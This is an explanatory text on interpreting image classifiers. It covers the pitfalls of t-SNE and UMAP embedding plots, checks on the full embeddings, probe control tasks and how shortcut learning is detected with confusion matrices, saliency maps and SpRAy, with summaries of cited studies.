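For clothing pictures, sandals, sneakers and ankle boots formed a triangle with most dots near its edges and few in the middle. The network's output was therefore usually split between two kinds of shoe, most often sandals and sneakers or sneakers and boots. Pullovers, coats and shirts also filled the inside of their triangle, so some images were ambiguous among all three. The UMAP plot separated the three shoe classes but couldn't show whether an image was ambiguous between two classes or among three. An ordinary confusion matrix can't show this either, because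 it counts only the predicted class.

The method also helps in following a network through training, because the viewpoint can stay fixed while the network changes. One digit classifier learned most digits early, but began to recognise 1s only at epoch 14 and 7s only at epoch 21. In the linear view, those digits visibly moved to their corners at these moments. In t-SNE and UMAP plots of the same epochs, all the dots moved a lot, which made the change hard to notice. (A chart of the loss for each class also shows it clearly, if someone thinks of making one.)

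Linear views become less useful as the number of dimensions grows. A random projection onto a plane keeps on average $2/p$ of the squared distance between two points in $p$ dimensions. That is 20% for ten probabilities but only about 0.1% for an embedding of 2,048 numbers, so a hidden layer that wide usually needs PCA first. Li and colleagues also accept that t-SNE and UMAP make better use of two dimensions for finding clusters. Two of them, Li and Scheidegger, later built a tool that compares layers and networks using aligned UMAP projections, described in *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour* (2021).

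## Checking what an embedding plot can support

People who look at an embedding plot usually conclude that certain images form a group, that two groups are far apart, or that one image is unlike all the others. These are claims about the embeddings themselves, which are vectors of perhaps 2,048 numbers, and a researcher can test them directly on those vectors.

### What people read into the plots

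Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business that contained embedding plots. In 65% of the papers, the authors compared several clusters, and in 48% they gave a meaning to the axes or to whole regions. Only 7% discussed outliers. The authors most often used the plot to confirm something. For example, one team measured honey with an electronic "tongue" and took separate groups in a PCA plot as evidence that the device could identify which flowers the honey came from.

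The review calls misreadings common but doesn't count them. Some papers compared the gaps between clusters even though the method did not preserve them. Others treated the four quadrants of the plot as four clusters, or ran t-tests on the projected coordinates. The review leaves out computer science, so it cannot show how often people misread plots of neural networks. Also, most of the papers used PCA, whose distances are easier to interpret than those of t-SNE. Cashman and colleagues suggest testing whether two classes are separable by training a classifier on the full data instead of judging by eye.

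### A constant that cancels

t-SNE converts the squared distances from each point into probabilities that the point would pick each of the others as its neighbour. Bergam and colleagues prove that adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance leaves these probabilities unchanged. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between points $i$ and $j$, then

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\; e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2} \sum_{k \neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}} = p_{j|i}.$$

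The factor $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$ multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so it cancels. Since the probabilities stay the same, so does their entropy, and the software arrives at the same $\sigma_i$ for any given perplexity. With $\sigma_i = 1$, for example:

| Squared distances | Probabilities | Farthest distance divided by nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 9 | 0.81, 0.18, 0.01 | 3 |
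| 101, 104, 109 | 0.81, 0.18, 0.01 | 1.04 |

t-SNE treats the two rows identically, even though the farthest neighbour is three times as far away as the nearest in the first row and all three are at almost the same distance in the second.

Data of the second kind are easy to construct by giving each point a new dimension of its own and moving the point a distance of $\sqrt{C/2}$ along that dimension. Any two points then differ by that amount in two of the new dimensions, which adds $C/2 + C/2 = C$ to their squared distance.

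Random noise has nearly the same effect. If every embedding contains independent noise spread over many dimensions, the noise adds about the same amount to every squared distance and has little effect on a t-SNE plot. This is often an advantage. When Bergam and colleagues drew points from two groups, the distances became more alike as the number of dimensions rose from 250 to 4,000, but the plots still showed the two groups.

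The drawback is that the plot can't show how strong the clusters are. A common measure of strength is the silhouette score. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster:

$$\text{silhouette} = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The silhouette score is averaged over all points and ranges from −1 to 1, with values near zero for clusters that hardly differ. Suppose two clusters have a squared distance of 1 between points in the same cluster and 9 between points in different clusters. The silhouette is $(3 - 1)/3 = 0.67$. Adding 100 to every squared distance lowers it to $(10.44 - 10.05)/10.44 = 0.04$ but does not change the t-SNE plots at any perplexity.

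Bergam and colleagues prove that for any clustered data set, there is another with a silhouette score arbitrarily close to zero and exactly the same possible t-SNE plots. They built such an "impostor" for measurements of 2,638 blood cells, and the two t-SNE plots were hard to tell apart. If the data are first reduced with PCA, the possible plots are no longer exactly the same, but in their tests, data sets with very different cluster strengths still produced similar plots. UMAP plots of the cells and the impostor were also similar, although some clusters were in different places.

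An impostor still contains real structure. Adding a constant doesn't change the order of a point's nearest neighbours, so a nearest-neighbour classifier would do equally well on both data sets. The t-SNE plot correctly shows that the groups exist, but it misleads anyone who takes the white space between them as a measure of how different they are.

### Nearly equal distances, averages and outliers

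The same property makes t-SNE unstable when all distances are nearly equal. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by no more than about 1%. Different changes produced strikingly different t-SNE plots, and UMAP was just as unstable on the same data. The team chose these changes deliberately, and random ones may have less effect. Still, class averages after neural collapse are also nearly equidistant, so small remaining differences could determine which clusters appear next to each other.

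A single extra point can also ruin a t-SNE plot. The team drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated correctly. They then added one point at the average of all the others, and the two clusters disappeared. In so many dimensions, the points are roughly the same distance apart, but the average is only about 0.71 times that distance from each of them. It therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of most points and pulls them towards the middle. The effect persisted with 5,000 points. A PCA plot barely changed, and UMAP was less sensitive to one such point, though several could distort its clusters.

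Researchers sometimes add class averages to the data before projecting it, so that they can mark them on the plot. Each average would probably become the nearest neighbour of many images in its class and draw them together, making the class look tighter than it is. Leaving the averages out of the projection is safer.

t-SNE tends to hide outliers. Suppose a point's squared distances to its three nearest neighbours are 10,001, 10,004 and 10,009. By the calculation above, its probabilities are the same as if those squared distances were 1, 4 and 9, so t-SNE pulls it strongly towards the three neighbours. The pull is about half what it would be if the point were also among its neighbours' nearest neighbours. Bergam and colleagues prove that in a large data set, t-SNE cannot place a point further from the rest than about 3.3 times the largest distance among the other points. In their experiments,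 an outlier's distance from the rest was seldom more than 0.2 times that largest distance, and some outliers landed in the middle of the other points.

Another test used 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. The frauds were outliers by standard measures, and PCA kept most of them apart, but t-SNE mixed them in with the ordinary transactions. UMAP tended to place outliers even deeper inside clusters. A misclassified image that sits among ordinary maples in a t-SNE or UMAP plot may therefore still have a very unusual embedding.

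### The dispute over two-dimensional plots

Biologists who measure gene activity in individual cells have argued about embedding plots for years. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) show that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably causes large distortions, and they compare the plots to forcing the data into the shape of an elephant. They conclude that the plots are counterproductive even for exploring data, and recommend methods that target a specific hypothesis.

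In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reply that this conclusion depends on unsuitable measures of quality. They agree that t-SNE and UMAP do not preserve distances. But they find that the plots contain biologically useful information when measured by whether neighbours stay together and known classes stay separate.

The two sides disagree less about what the plots preserve than about whether they are useful. When de Bodt and colleagues compared six methods, t-SNE preserved neighbours best, while PCA and MDS preserved overall distances best, which gives some support to both sides. The review favours careful use and lists discoveries that began with such plots, including clusters of retracted papers, wrong labels and duplicated samples. The review is not neutral, since Kobak helped write both it and the reply. But researchers could confirm each of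 these discoveries without the plot, for example by looking up whether a paper had been retracted.

The defenders can also cite proofs from 2018 and 2019, described by Bergam and colleagues, that t-SNE separates clusters in its plot if the original clusters are roughly spherical and far enough apart. Real data may not meet these conditions. A 2021 study found well-clustered data sets that did not, and t-SNE failed to show their clusters even after careful tuning. The proofs also predict the plot from the data, whereas a reader needs to infer the data's structure from the plot. A visible gap therefore doesn't prove that clusters are far apart, and a plot without gaps doesn't prove that there are no clusters.

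### How much a plot preserves

Neighbour overlap, the share of each point's $k$ nearest neighbours that the plot keeps, needs a correction for chance, because large neighbourhoods overlap even in a random plot. If $k$ is half the data, the expected overlap is already 50%. In *Quantifying local and global fidelity of nonlinear embeddings*, Han (2026) corrects for this with

$$v_k = \frac{o_k - c_k}{1 - c_k}, \qquad c_k = \frac{k}{n - 1},$$

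where $o_k$ is the observed overlap, $c_k$ is the overlap expected by chance and $n$ is the number of points. A random plot scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1, whatever the size of the neighbourhood. Han uses $k = 10$ to measure local quality. For global quality, he averages the score over neighbourhoods that contain 30% to 50% of the data.

On the 70,000 MNIST images, t-SNE scored higher than PCA locally (0.377 versus 0.007) but lower globally (0.187 versus 0.301). The two methods did equally well on neighbourhoods of about 14,000 images, or 20% of the data. Each digit makes up about 10% of MNIST, so t-SNE is the better choice for looking within one digit, and PCA is better for comparing large groups of digits.

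Neither plot is very reliable at the larger scale. For each digit in a sample of about 2,000, Han split the other digits into a nearer half and a farther half, first by distance in the plot and then by distance in the original data. The two splits agreed 66% of the time for PCA and 59% for t-SNE, compared with 50% for guessing.

Han also tested whether such differences could be due to chance. t-SNE was better locally on all twelve large data sets. PCA was better globally on nine, but on three of those, including MNIST, the margin was narrow. On two others the global difference could be due to chance, and on a set of shopping data t-SNE was better both locally and globally. The MNIST result counts as narrow because it depends on how the test estimates its error. Dividing the data into 10 blocks instead of 20 raises the p-value to 0.061. The common rule that t-SNE is for local structure and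 PCA for global structure is therefore less dependable in its claim about PCA, and it is worth measuring how well each method preserves both kinds of structure on the embeddings at hand.

Overlap scores don't explain why an expected cluster is missing from a plot. van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, look for the cause by checking the neighbour weights that t-SNE or UMAP calculates before it places any dots. They define two measures for each point:

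- Precision is the share of the point's total neighbour weight that goes to points with the same label.
- Recall is the share of all points with the same label that are among its neighbours.

Suppose a maple has three neighbours with weights of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, and the second is an oak while the others are maples. Its precision is the weight on the other maples, 0.82. If most maples have low precision, the plot is unlikely to separate them from oaks, and the researcher should try a smaller neighbourhood or accept that the embeddings are mixed. If precision is high but the plot still mixes the two classes, the problem is how the dots were placed. Checking recall helps the researcher avoid making the neighbourhood too small, which raises precision but can split a class into several clusters.

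### Checks on the full embeddings

Nearest-neighbour accuracy is the most direct check of a class cluster. For each held-out image, the researcher finds the ten other images with the nearest embeddings, predicts the class most of them belong to, and records how often the prediction is correct. If maples and oaks overlap in the plot but this accuracy is 95%, the projection lost the difference between them.

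Nearest-neighbour accuracy can't show how weak an impostor data set's clusters are, because the impostor has the same nearest neighbours as the original, but the silhouette score of the full embeddings can. If accuracy is high and the silhouette is near zero, the classes differ consistently, but only by a little compared with the variation within each class. This is common in high dimensions and does not mean the classes are mixed.

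Besides exaggerating clusters, t-SNE and UMAP are known to fail to show differences in density, and they can suggest gradual paths between groups where none exist, according to *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*. Conclusions about density or paths between groups therefore need their own checks.

| Reading | Check on the full embeddings |
|---|---|
| These images form a cluster | Nearest-neighbour accuracy and silhouette |
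| These two clusters are far apart | Distance between the cluster averages, compared with the distances within each cluster |
| This image is (or is not) an outlier | Distance to its tenth nearest neighbour, compared with the same distance for other images |
| This cluster is tighter than that one | Average distance between images in each cluster |
| These groups form a gradual path | Whether images with intermediate embeddings exist between neighbouring groups |

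If a researcher notices a group in the plot, draws a line around it and calculates its silhouette, the score will tend to look good because the plot already put similar embeddings together. A fairer test is to write down what the images seem to have in common, such as green leaves, and have someone mark that property in a new batch of images without seeing the plot. Nearest-neighbour accuracy for the property in the new batch then shows whether the group was real.

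A researcher who repeats the projection with several seeds should start some of the runs from random positions, because a fixed PCA start may hide how much the layout can vary. Even a stable layout does not prove that the clusters are strong, since a dataset with weak clusters can produce the same stable picture as the original.

Finally, the researcher should run the same images through an untrained network of the same design, because some classes already look different in the raw pixels. t-SNE separates most MNIST digits from the pixels alone, so clusters of digits in an embedding plot may have little to do with training. If nearest-neighbour accuracy is 92% for the trained network and 88% for the untrained one, training accounts for only four percentage points, which a plot of the trained network alone would not show.

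### What the network represents and what it uses

Even a difference that passes all these checks may have no effect on the network's predictions. At the last hidden layer, simple algebra shows why. If $h$ is an image's embedding, the ratio of the probabilities of two classes $a$ and $b$ depends only on the difference between their logits:

$$\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = (w_a - w_b)^\top h + b_a - b_b$$

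With $C$ classes, the vectors $w_a - w_b$ span at most $C - 1$ independent directions. The embryo classifier has 2,048 activations in this layer and five classes, so at most four directions affect its probabilities. An embedding can move any distance along the other 2,044 or more without changing the probabilities. But a linear probe can use information from all 2,048 directions, and t-SNE weights them all equally when it measures distances.

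An embedding plot doesn't show which parts of the embedding a network uses. In an invented example, two networks detect collapsed lungs in X-rays and produce the same embedding $(h_1, h_2)$, where $h_1$ reflects the collapse and $h_2$ reflects whether a chest drain is visible. The first network's score is $2h_1$ and the second's is $h_1 + h_2$. Their embedding plots are identical and a probe detects the drain equally well in both, but only the second network uses the drain in its score.

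For the last hidden layer, a researcher with the weights can test this without a probe by keeping only the part of each embedding that lies in the $C - 1$ directions and repeating the plot or the nearest-neighbour test. If a group disappears, the final step of the network does not use the information that set it apart. An earlier layer may still have used that information to calculate the parts of the embedding that the final step does use. For example, an earlier layer could have used leaf colour to raise the maple score, even if the final step ignores the leaf colour information that remains in the embedding.

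### Control tasks for probes

A probe's accuracy on its training images can also be misleading. A linear probe with 2,048 inputs can normally fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 2,049 training images, so perfect accuracy on 1,000 training images is no evidence that the embedding contains the property.

Testing on held-out images solves most of this problem, but not if the training and test sets contain related examples. Suppose a researcher has ten X-rays from each of 200 patients and wants to know whether the embeddings encode which of two scanners the hospital used for each image. If all of a patient's X-rays came from the same scanner, the probe could learn to recognise each patient and associate them with a scanner.

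A control task measures how much of the accuracy could come from such memorising. The researcher tosses a coin for each patient, gives all of that patient's images the resulting label, and trains the same kind of probe on the same split. These labels have no connection with the scanner, so the probe can predict them only by recognising the patient. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

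| | Scanner | Coin toss | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe 1 | 90% | 86% | 4 points |
| Probe 2 | 88% | 54% | 34 points |

In this invented example, the second probe is slightly less accurate but gives much better evidence that the embeddings contain information about the scanner. Keeping all of a patient's images on the same side of the split would also prevent memorising, and is better when there are enough patients. The same probe should then be run on embeddings from an untrained network, since a scanner may leave marks that are just as easy to detect from the pixels.

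### Removing information from the embedding

A control task shows that a probe has found real information. To learn whether the network uses it, the researcher has to remove the information and run the rest of the network again. If $v$ is the direction the probe reads, scaled to length one, then

$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v$$

is the same embedding without its component in that direction. In the two invented networks, an X-ray with $h = (0.5, 1)$ scores 1 in the first and 1.5 in the second. Removing the drain changes the embedding to $(0.5, 0)$. The first network's score is still 1, but the second's drops to 0.5.

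In a real network, removing one direction is rarely enough, because several directions may carry the same information. The researcher trains a new probe on the altered embeddings, removes the direction it finds, and repeats this until a new probe does no better than guessing on held-out images. Each removal also discards some other information, so the test needs a control that removes the same number of other directions. Directions that carry as much variation as the removed ones make a better control than random directions, since a single random direction out of 2,048 usually carries very little of the variation.

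A greater danger is that the probe may learn a correlated property. If most patients with a collapsed lung have a drain and few others do, a probe for drains will partly learn to recognise collapsed lungs. Removing the probe's direction would then make the diagnosis less accurate even if the network ignores drains. Training the probe only on images of collapsed lungs, some with drains and some without, reduces this problem, though the two groups may still differ in other ways, such as the size of the collapse.

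The altered embeddings may also be unlike any that the network produces from real images. A smaller edit shifts each embedding only by the average difference between the embeddings of images with and without a drain. If the score changes with this shift but hardly changes with an equally large shift in a control direction, the network probably uses the drain. If the score doesn't change, the network may still use the drain in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or pass the information around that layer through a skip connection. Editing the drain out of the X-ray itself avoids both problems, because it removes the information before it enters the network.

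## Using the three plots together to look for a shortcut

Editing a chest drain out of an X-ray is a good test, but a researcher must first suspect that the drain is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the network. Hegazy's *Deep Learning Interpretability* describes a 2018 case in which a skin-cancer classifier had learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer, because clinicians tend to measure the lesions that worry them. The classifier was as accurate as dermatologists, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem. Each of the three plots can help a researcher form such a suspicion, which an intervention can then confirm or rule out.

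### From errors to an intervention

The search works best when it starts with all the test images and narrows down to a few. It begins with the confusion matrix, split by whatever the researcher knows about the images, such as the hospital, the camera or the presence of a ruler. Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs, half of them of cancers. A ruler appears beside 450 of the 500 cancers and 50 of the 500 harmless lesions. A network that does nothing but detect rulers would get these results:

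| | With a ruler | Without a ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers recognised | 450 of 450 | 0 of 50 |
| Harmless lesions recognised | 0 of 50 | 450 of 450 |

The network's overall accuracy and its recall for each class are all 90%. Only the split shows that it fails on all 100 photographs in which the ruler and the diagnosis don't match. If the test set contained no such photographs, the network would score 100% and no confusion matrix could reveal the shortcut, which is a reason to collect some deliberately.

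The second step is to colour an embedding plot by metadata. This helps most with properties that nobody can point to in a picture. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. A scanner may affect the whole image only slightly, but X-rays from different scanners could still form separate groups in the embeddings. The researcher should plot one class at a time, because if most fractures come from one scanner, a plot of both classes would separate the scanners even if the network responded only to fractures. When a group matches none of the recorded properties, the researcher can open twenty of its images, look for something they share, and split the confusion matrix by that property.

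Saliency maps come third because someone has to look at each one. The earlier steps show which images to choose, including some errors, some confident correct answers, and some images with and without the suspected feature. According to the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, a map can confirm a shortcut only if the image contains the suspected feature and the map explains the class that the feature goes with. For the ruler, that means a map of the cancer score for a photograph with a ruler in it.

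The last step is to add the feature to images that lack it, or to remove it from images that have it. Adebayo and colleagues measure the effect with what they call a spurious score. If $\hat{y}(x)$ is the predicted class of an image without the feature, $x^+$ is the same image with the feature added, and $j$ is the class that the feature goes with, then

$$\text{spurious score} = P\left(\hat{y}(x^+) = j \;\middle|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\right).$$

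For example, if the network classifies 200 photographs without a ruler as harmless, and pasting in a ruler changes 180 of those answers to "cancer", the score is 0.9. The study treats a network as relying on the feature if the score is above 0.85, and as not relying on it if the score is below 0.1. As a control, pasting in something else of the same size, such as a strip of plain paper, should change few of the answers.

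The plots complement each other as follows:

| Plot | What it can find | What it misses | Which plot covers the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrix, split by subgroup | Subgroups with unusually many errors | Subgroups that nobody has recorded | Embedding plot |
| | | The part of the image responsible | Saliency map |
| Embedding plot, coloured by metadata | Groups that share a property, even an invisible one | Where in the image the property appears | Saliency map |
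| | | Whether the group has more errors | Confusion matrix |
| Saliency map | A feature in one place, such as a tag or a ruler | Features spread over the whole image | Embedding plot |
| | | How many images the feature affects | Confusion matrix |

None of the three shows that changing the feature would change the prediction. That gap is why the intervention comes at the end.

### A marker planted in the corner

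The best way to find out whether the plots reveal a shortcut is to plant one. Birchfield does this with a small network that separates cats from automobiles in CIFAR-10, trained on 300 images of each. A second network learned from the same images, except that every automobile had a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner. Their accuracy was:

| Network | Unmarked test images | Marked test images |
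|---|---|---|
| Trained without the marker | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| Trained with the marker | 63.0% | 98.0% |

When the marker is present, the shortcut network looks much better than the clean one. Held-out images from the same source as the training data would all have had the marker, so anyone choosing between the two networks by their accuracy on such images would have picked the wrong one.

Birchfield gives only the overall accuracy, but we can estimate the recall for cars if we assume that half of the test images are cars and that only the cars carry the marker in the marked test. The second assumption seems likely, because a network that relied on the marker would have classified many marked cats as cars and could hardly have scored 98%. The cat images are then the same in both tests, so the recall for cats is too. An accuracy of 98% on the marked test means that the recalls for cats and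 cars add up to 196%, so the recall for cats must be at least 96%. On the unmarked images the two recalls add up to 126%, so the recall for cars is between 26% and 30%.

A confusion matrix for the unmarked images would therefore have more than two thirds of the cars in the cat column and almost no cats in the car column. Such one-sided errors suggest that the network gives one answer when it detects a particular cue and the other whenever the cue is missing. Under the same assumptions, the marker corrects at least about 95% of the cars that the network would otherwise miss, so the spurious score for cars is well above 0.85.

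Birchfield then checked how often the highest point of a saliency map fell inside the marker's square:

| Network | Test images | Gradient map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the marker | Marked | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the marker | Marked | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the marker | Unmarked | 56% | 92% |

The square covers 25 of the 1,024 pixels, so a randomly placed peak would land there about 2.4% of the time. The clean network is the control, and its result of 0% shows that brightness alone does not attract the peak to the square. Both methods pass easily on marked images.

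The unmarked images are harder to judge, because the maps peak on a corner that contains nothing special. Birchfield treats this as evidence that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy detector when the marker is not visible. One could equally call it an error, since the map highlights a corner with no visible marker.

The gradient map measures sensitivity, and its peak is correct because painting a white square in that corner does change the score. When the network calls an unmarked car a cat, the missing marker is probably the main reason. The map would still fail a deletion test, because covering an empty corner changes the score very little. To test a map that highlights a missing feature, the researcher has to add that feature to the image.

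The case for Grad-CAM is weaker. It multiplies each feature map by a single weight, so the position of the peak can come only from the activations, and some feature map must be active in the corner even without the marker. That feature map might respond to the edge of the image or to a plain corner, which the network could have learned to treat as evidence for "cat". In either case, the map correctly indicates a problem with the network, but it misleads anyone who takes it to mean that the corner of this photograph contains a marker. The higher percentage doesn't show that the method is more faithful either, because a method that highlighted the same corner for this network whatever the input would score 100% on both marked and unmarked images. Painting the square in a different corner and recomputing the maps would show whether the peak follows the marker.

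Birchfield also made a t-SNE projection of embeddings from a trained network and an untrained one, without looking for the shortcut. The nearest other dot had the same class for 78% of the trained network's dots and about 62% of the untrained network's, so training accounts for about 16 percentage points.

This check would not expose the shortcut, because a network that detects the marker would probably produce two tidy clusters on marked images, one for each class. A more informative plot would show cats, marked cars and unmarked cars in three colours. If the network relies on the marker, the unmarked cars should lie among the cats. Birchfield's notes leave a similar comparison as an exercise and come with code, so a reader can try it.

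### Clustering the saliency maps

In the planted experiment, the researcher knew which corner to check. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a shortcut that nobody had planted. The study compared a neural network with an older type of model, a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. A Fisher vector classifier summarises small patches of the image statistically and applies a linear rule to the summary. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with average precision (a summary of precision across thresholds) of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the older classifier.

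Their saliency maps, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, were very different. The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's often highlighted a tag in the lower left corner that named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing. When the team cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the picture as a horse. Removing the tag hardly affected the neural network. Only the older classifier relied on the tag, although people often cite this case as a warning about neural networks.

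Lapuschkin and colleagues first noticed the tag by looking at individual maps, which is too slow for a whole data set. They therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which groups the maps automatically:

1. Compute a saliency map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20.
3. Link each map to its nearest neighbours among the other maps.
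4. Use the links to estimate how many separate groups there are, and show the groups to a person.

The fourth step uses a matrix $W$ that contains a 1 for each pair of linked maps and a 0 for every other pair. If $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the number of links of each map, the graph Laplacian is

$$L = D - W,$$

and the number of its eigenvalues that equal zero is the number of groups with no links between them. For example, if map A is linked only to B, and C only to D, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. An extra link between B and C joins the groups, and the eigenvalues become 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. In real data nearly all groups have a few links between them, so the researcher looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump.

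SpRAy found four groups in the older classifier's horse maps. One showed a horse and rider, another showed hurdles and other riding equipment, and two showed the source tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The neural network's maps of the same photographs formed a single main group, and so did the photographs themselves. This comparison is a good control because it shows that the four groups came from the classifier and not just from the pictures.

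SpRAy also revealed a shortcut that the team had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye. The neural network needs square images, so the team had filled the space beside each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes this filling was usually plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing how they filled the space strongly affected the network's output.

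One source tag produced two groups, probably because shrinking upright and wide photographs to the same shape put it in different places. SpRAy compares maps position by position, so it is good at finding shortcuts that stay in one place, such as tags and borders. A ruler that lies at a different angle in every photograph might not form a group. A person still has to decide whether a group is a problem. Hurdles, for example, are real evidence that a picture shows a horse, but they would not help the network recognize a horse in a field.

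Shortcuts in medical images are often harder to locate than a tag. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) presents a method for scoring how much each region of an image contributes to a suspected shortcut. In networks trained on photographs of celebrities, the highest scores fell on the lower part of the face, which differs between men and women. As the training data made the shortcut less useful, the scores moved towards the hair. In chest X-rays the scores were much more spread out, which the paper attributes to the shortcut features being diffuse. In brain scans they were concentrated in regions that plausibly differ in shape between the sexes. A radiologist would have little chance of recognising the spread-out pattern from one ordinary saliency map of a chest X-ray. An embedding plot coloured by sex, or separate confusion matrices for men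 and women, would be a better place to start.

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) clusters maps of shortcut regions to find patterns that recur across images, then carries out the final step of the search by altering those regions to see whether the fixed network's performance changes. This is a sensible extension of SpRAy, because a cluster alone only suggests what to alter.

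### Whether people notice the fault

A faithful map is useful only if the person looking at it draws the right conclusion. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested the maps and the people separately. They pasted every bird in their training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network sorted pictures of empty sky and bamboo, with no animals in them, with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

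The team then compared maps from 15 methods with two reference maps. Against the first, which marked the whole background and none of the animal, 13 methods had a similarity (SSIM) of 0.44 to 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. Against the second, all 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98. The second reference was much easier to match because the team made it from each method's own map of the background without the animal. Still, most methods put weight on the background.

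The people did less well. In the study, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each network. These were the median ratings:

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
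| Background shortcut | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

For the shortcut network, most participants reported that the maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. Participants rejected the network trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong. The maps would not have helped them, because a training image's maps looked much the same whether its label was right or wrong, with a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99. The paper acknowledges that people may have relied on the answers because they already knew something about dogs, and might use the maps more in an unfamiliar task.

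These participants saw images that contained the shortcut. The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues asked the harder question of what happens when nobody suspects one. The team planted three signals, each tied to a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, and a slight blur of the background. They used X-rays of hands (to estimate the age of the bones), X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. For each signal they compared a network that relied on it with a clean one. Here are some of the similarities for the tag:

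| Maps compared | Hands, gradient | Hands, guided backpropagation | Dogs, gradient | Dogs, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged images, against an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Clean network on tagged images, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Shortcut network against clean network, on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

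The second row undercuts the apparent success in the top row. For gradient maps of dogs, the clean network matched the ideal map of the tag slightly better than the network that used the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps are prone to false alarms. This seems to contradict the result from Birchfield's clean network, whose maps never peaked on the marker, but the two measures are different. SSIM compares whole pictures, and most of the ideal map is blank, so a map that is dark nearly everywhere may score well without marking the tag strongly. The false alarms may therefore be less severe than the scores indicate. A researcher can avoid the problem by measuring how much of a map's total falls on the suspected feature, and doing the same for a clean network.

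The bottom row represents someone who has only untagged images and does not know about the tag. With guided backpropagation, the two networks' maps of hands were highly similar, so nothing would have alerted that person. With plain gradients the maps did differ, since the paper treats a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, but a user normally has only one network and no clean copy to compare it with.

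*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply published within the year, argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this. It too compares explanations from networks with and without a shortcut. A measurable difference shows that the explanations contain information about the fault, but the user still has to recognise that information as a sign of a fault. A practical compromise is to train a second network on data from another hospital or camera and look closely at the images for which the two networks' maps differ most.

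The saliency methods performed poorly on the blurred background even when the signal was known. Adebayo and colleagues cite a separate study in which Zhou and colleagues reached the same conclusion about signals that are not clearly visible. A blur has no single location, so a saliency map, which shows locations, is poorly suited to showing it.

The same paper reports a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Some of them received a warning about possible shortcuts and the others did not. Besides SmoothGrad, the study tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines in advance, and a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction. These are the median ratings, again from 1 to 5:

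| Explanation | Clean network, no warning | Clean network, warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led participants to clearly reject the shortcut network. All three did lower its median rating from 4 to 3, and the paper marks these differences as statistically significant. For the influential training images, the drop means little, because participants gave the clean network a 3 as well. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV gave the shortcut network a 2, and TCAV works only if someone has already thought of the concept to test. The study therefore gives much stronger support for using explanations to check for a suspected shortcut than for using them to discover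 an unsuspected one.

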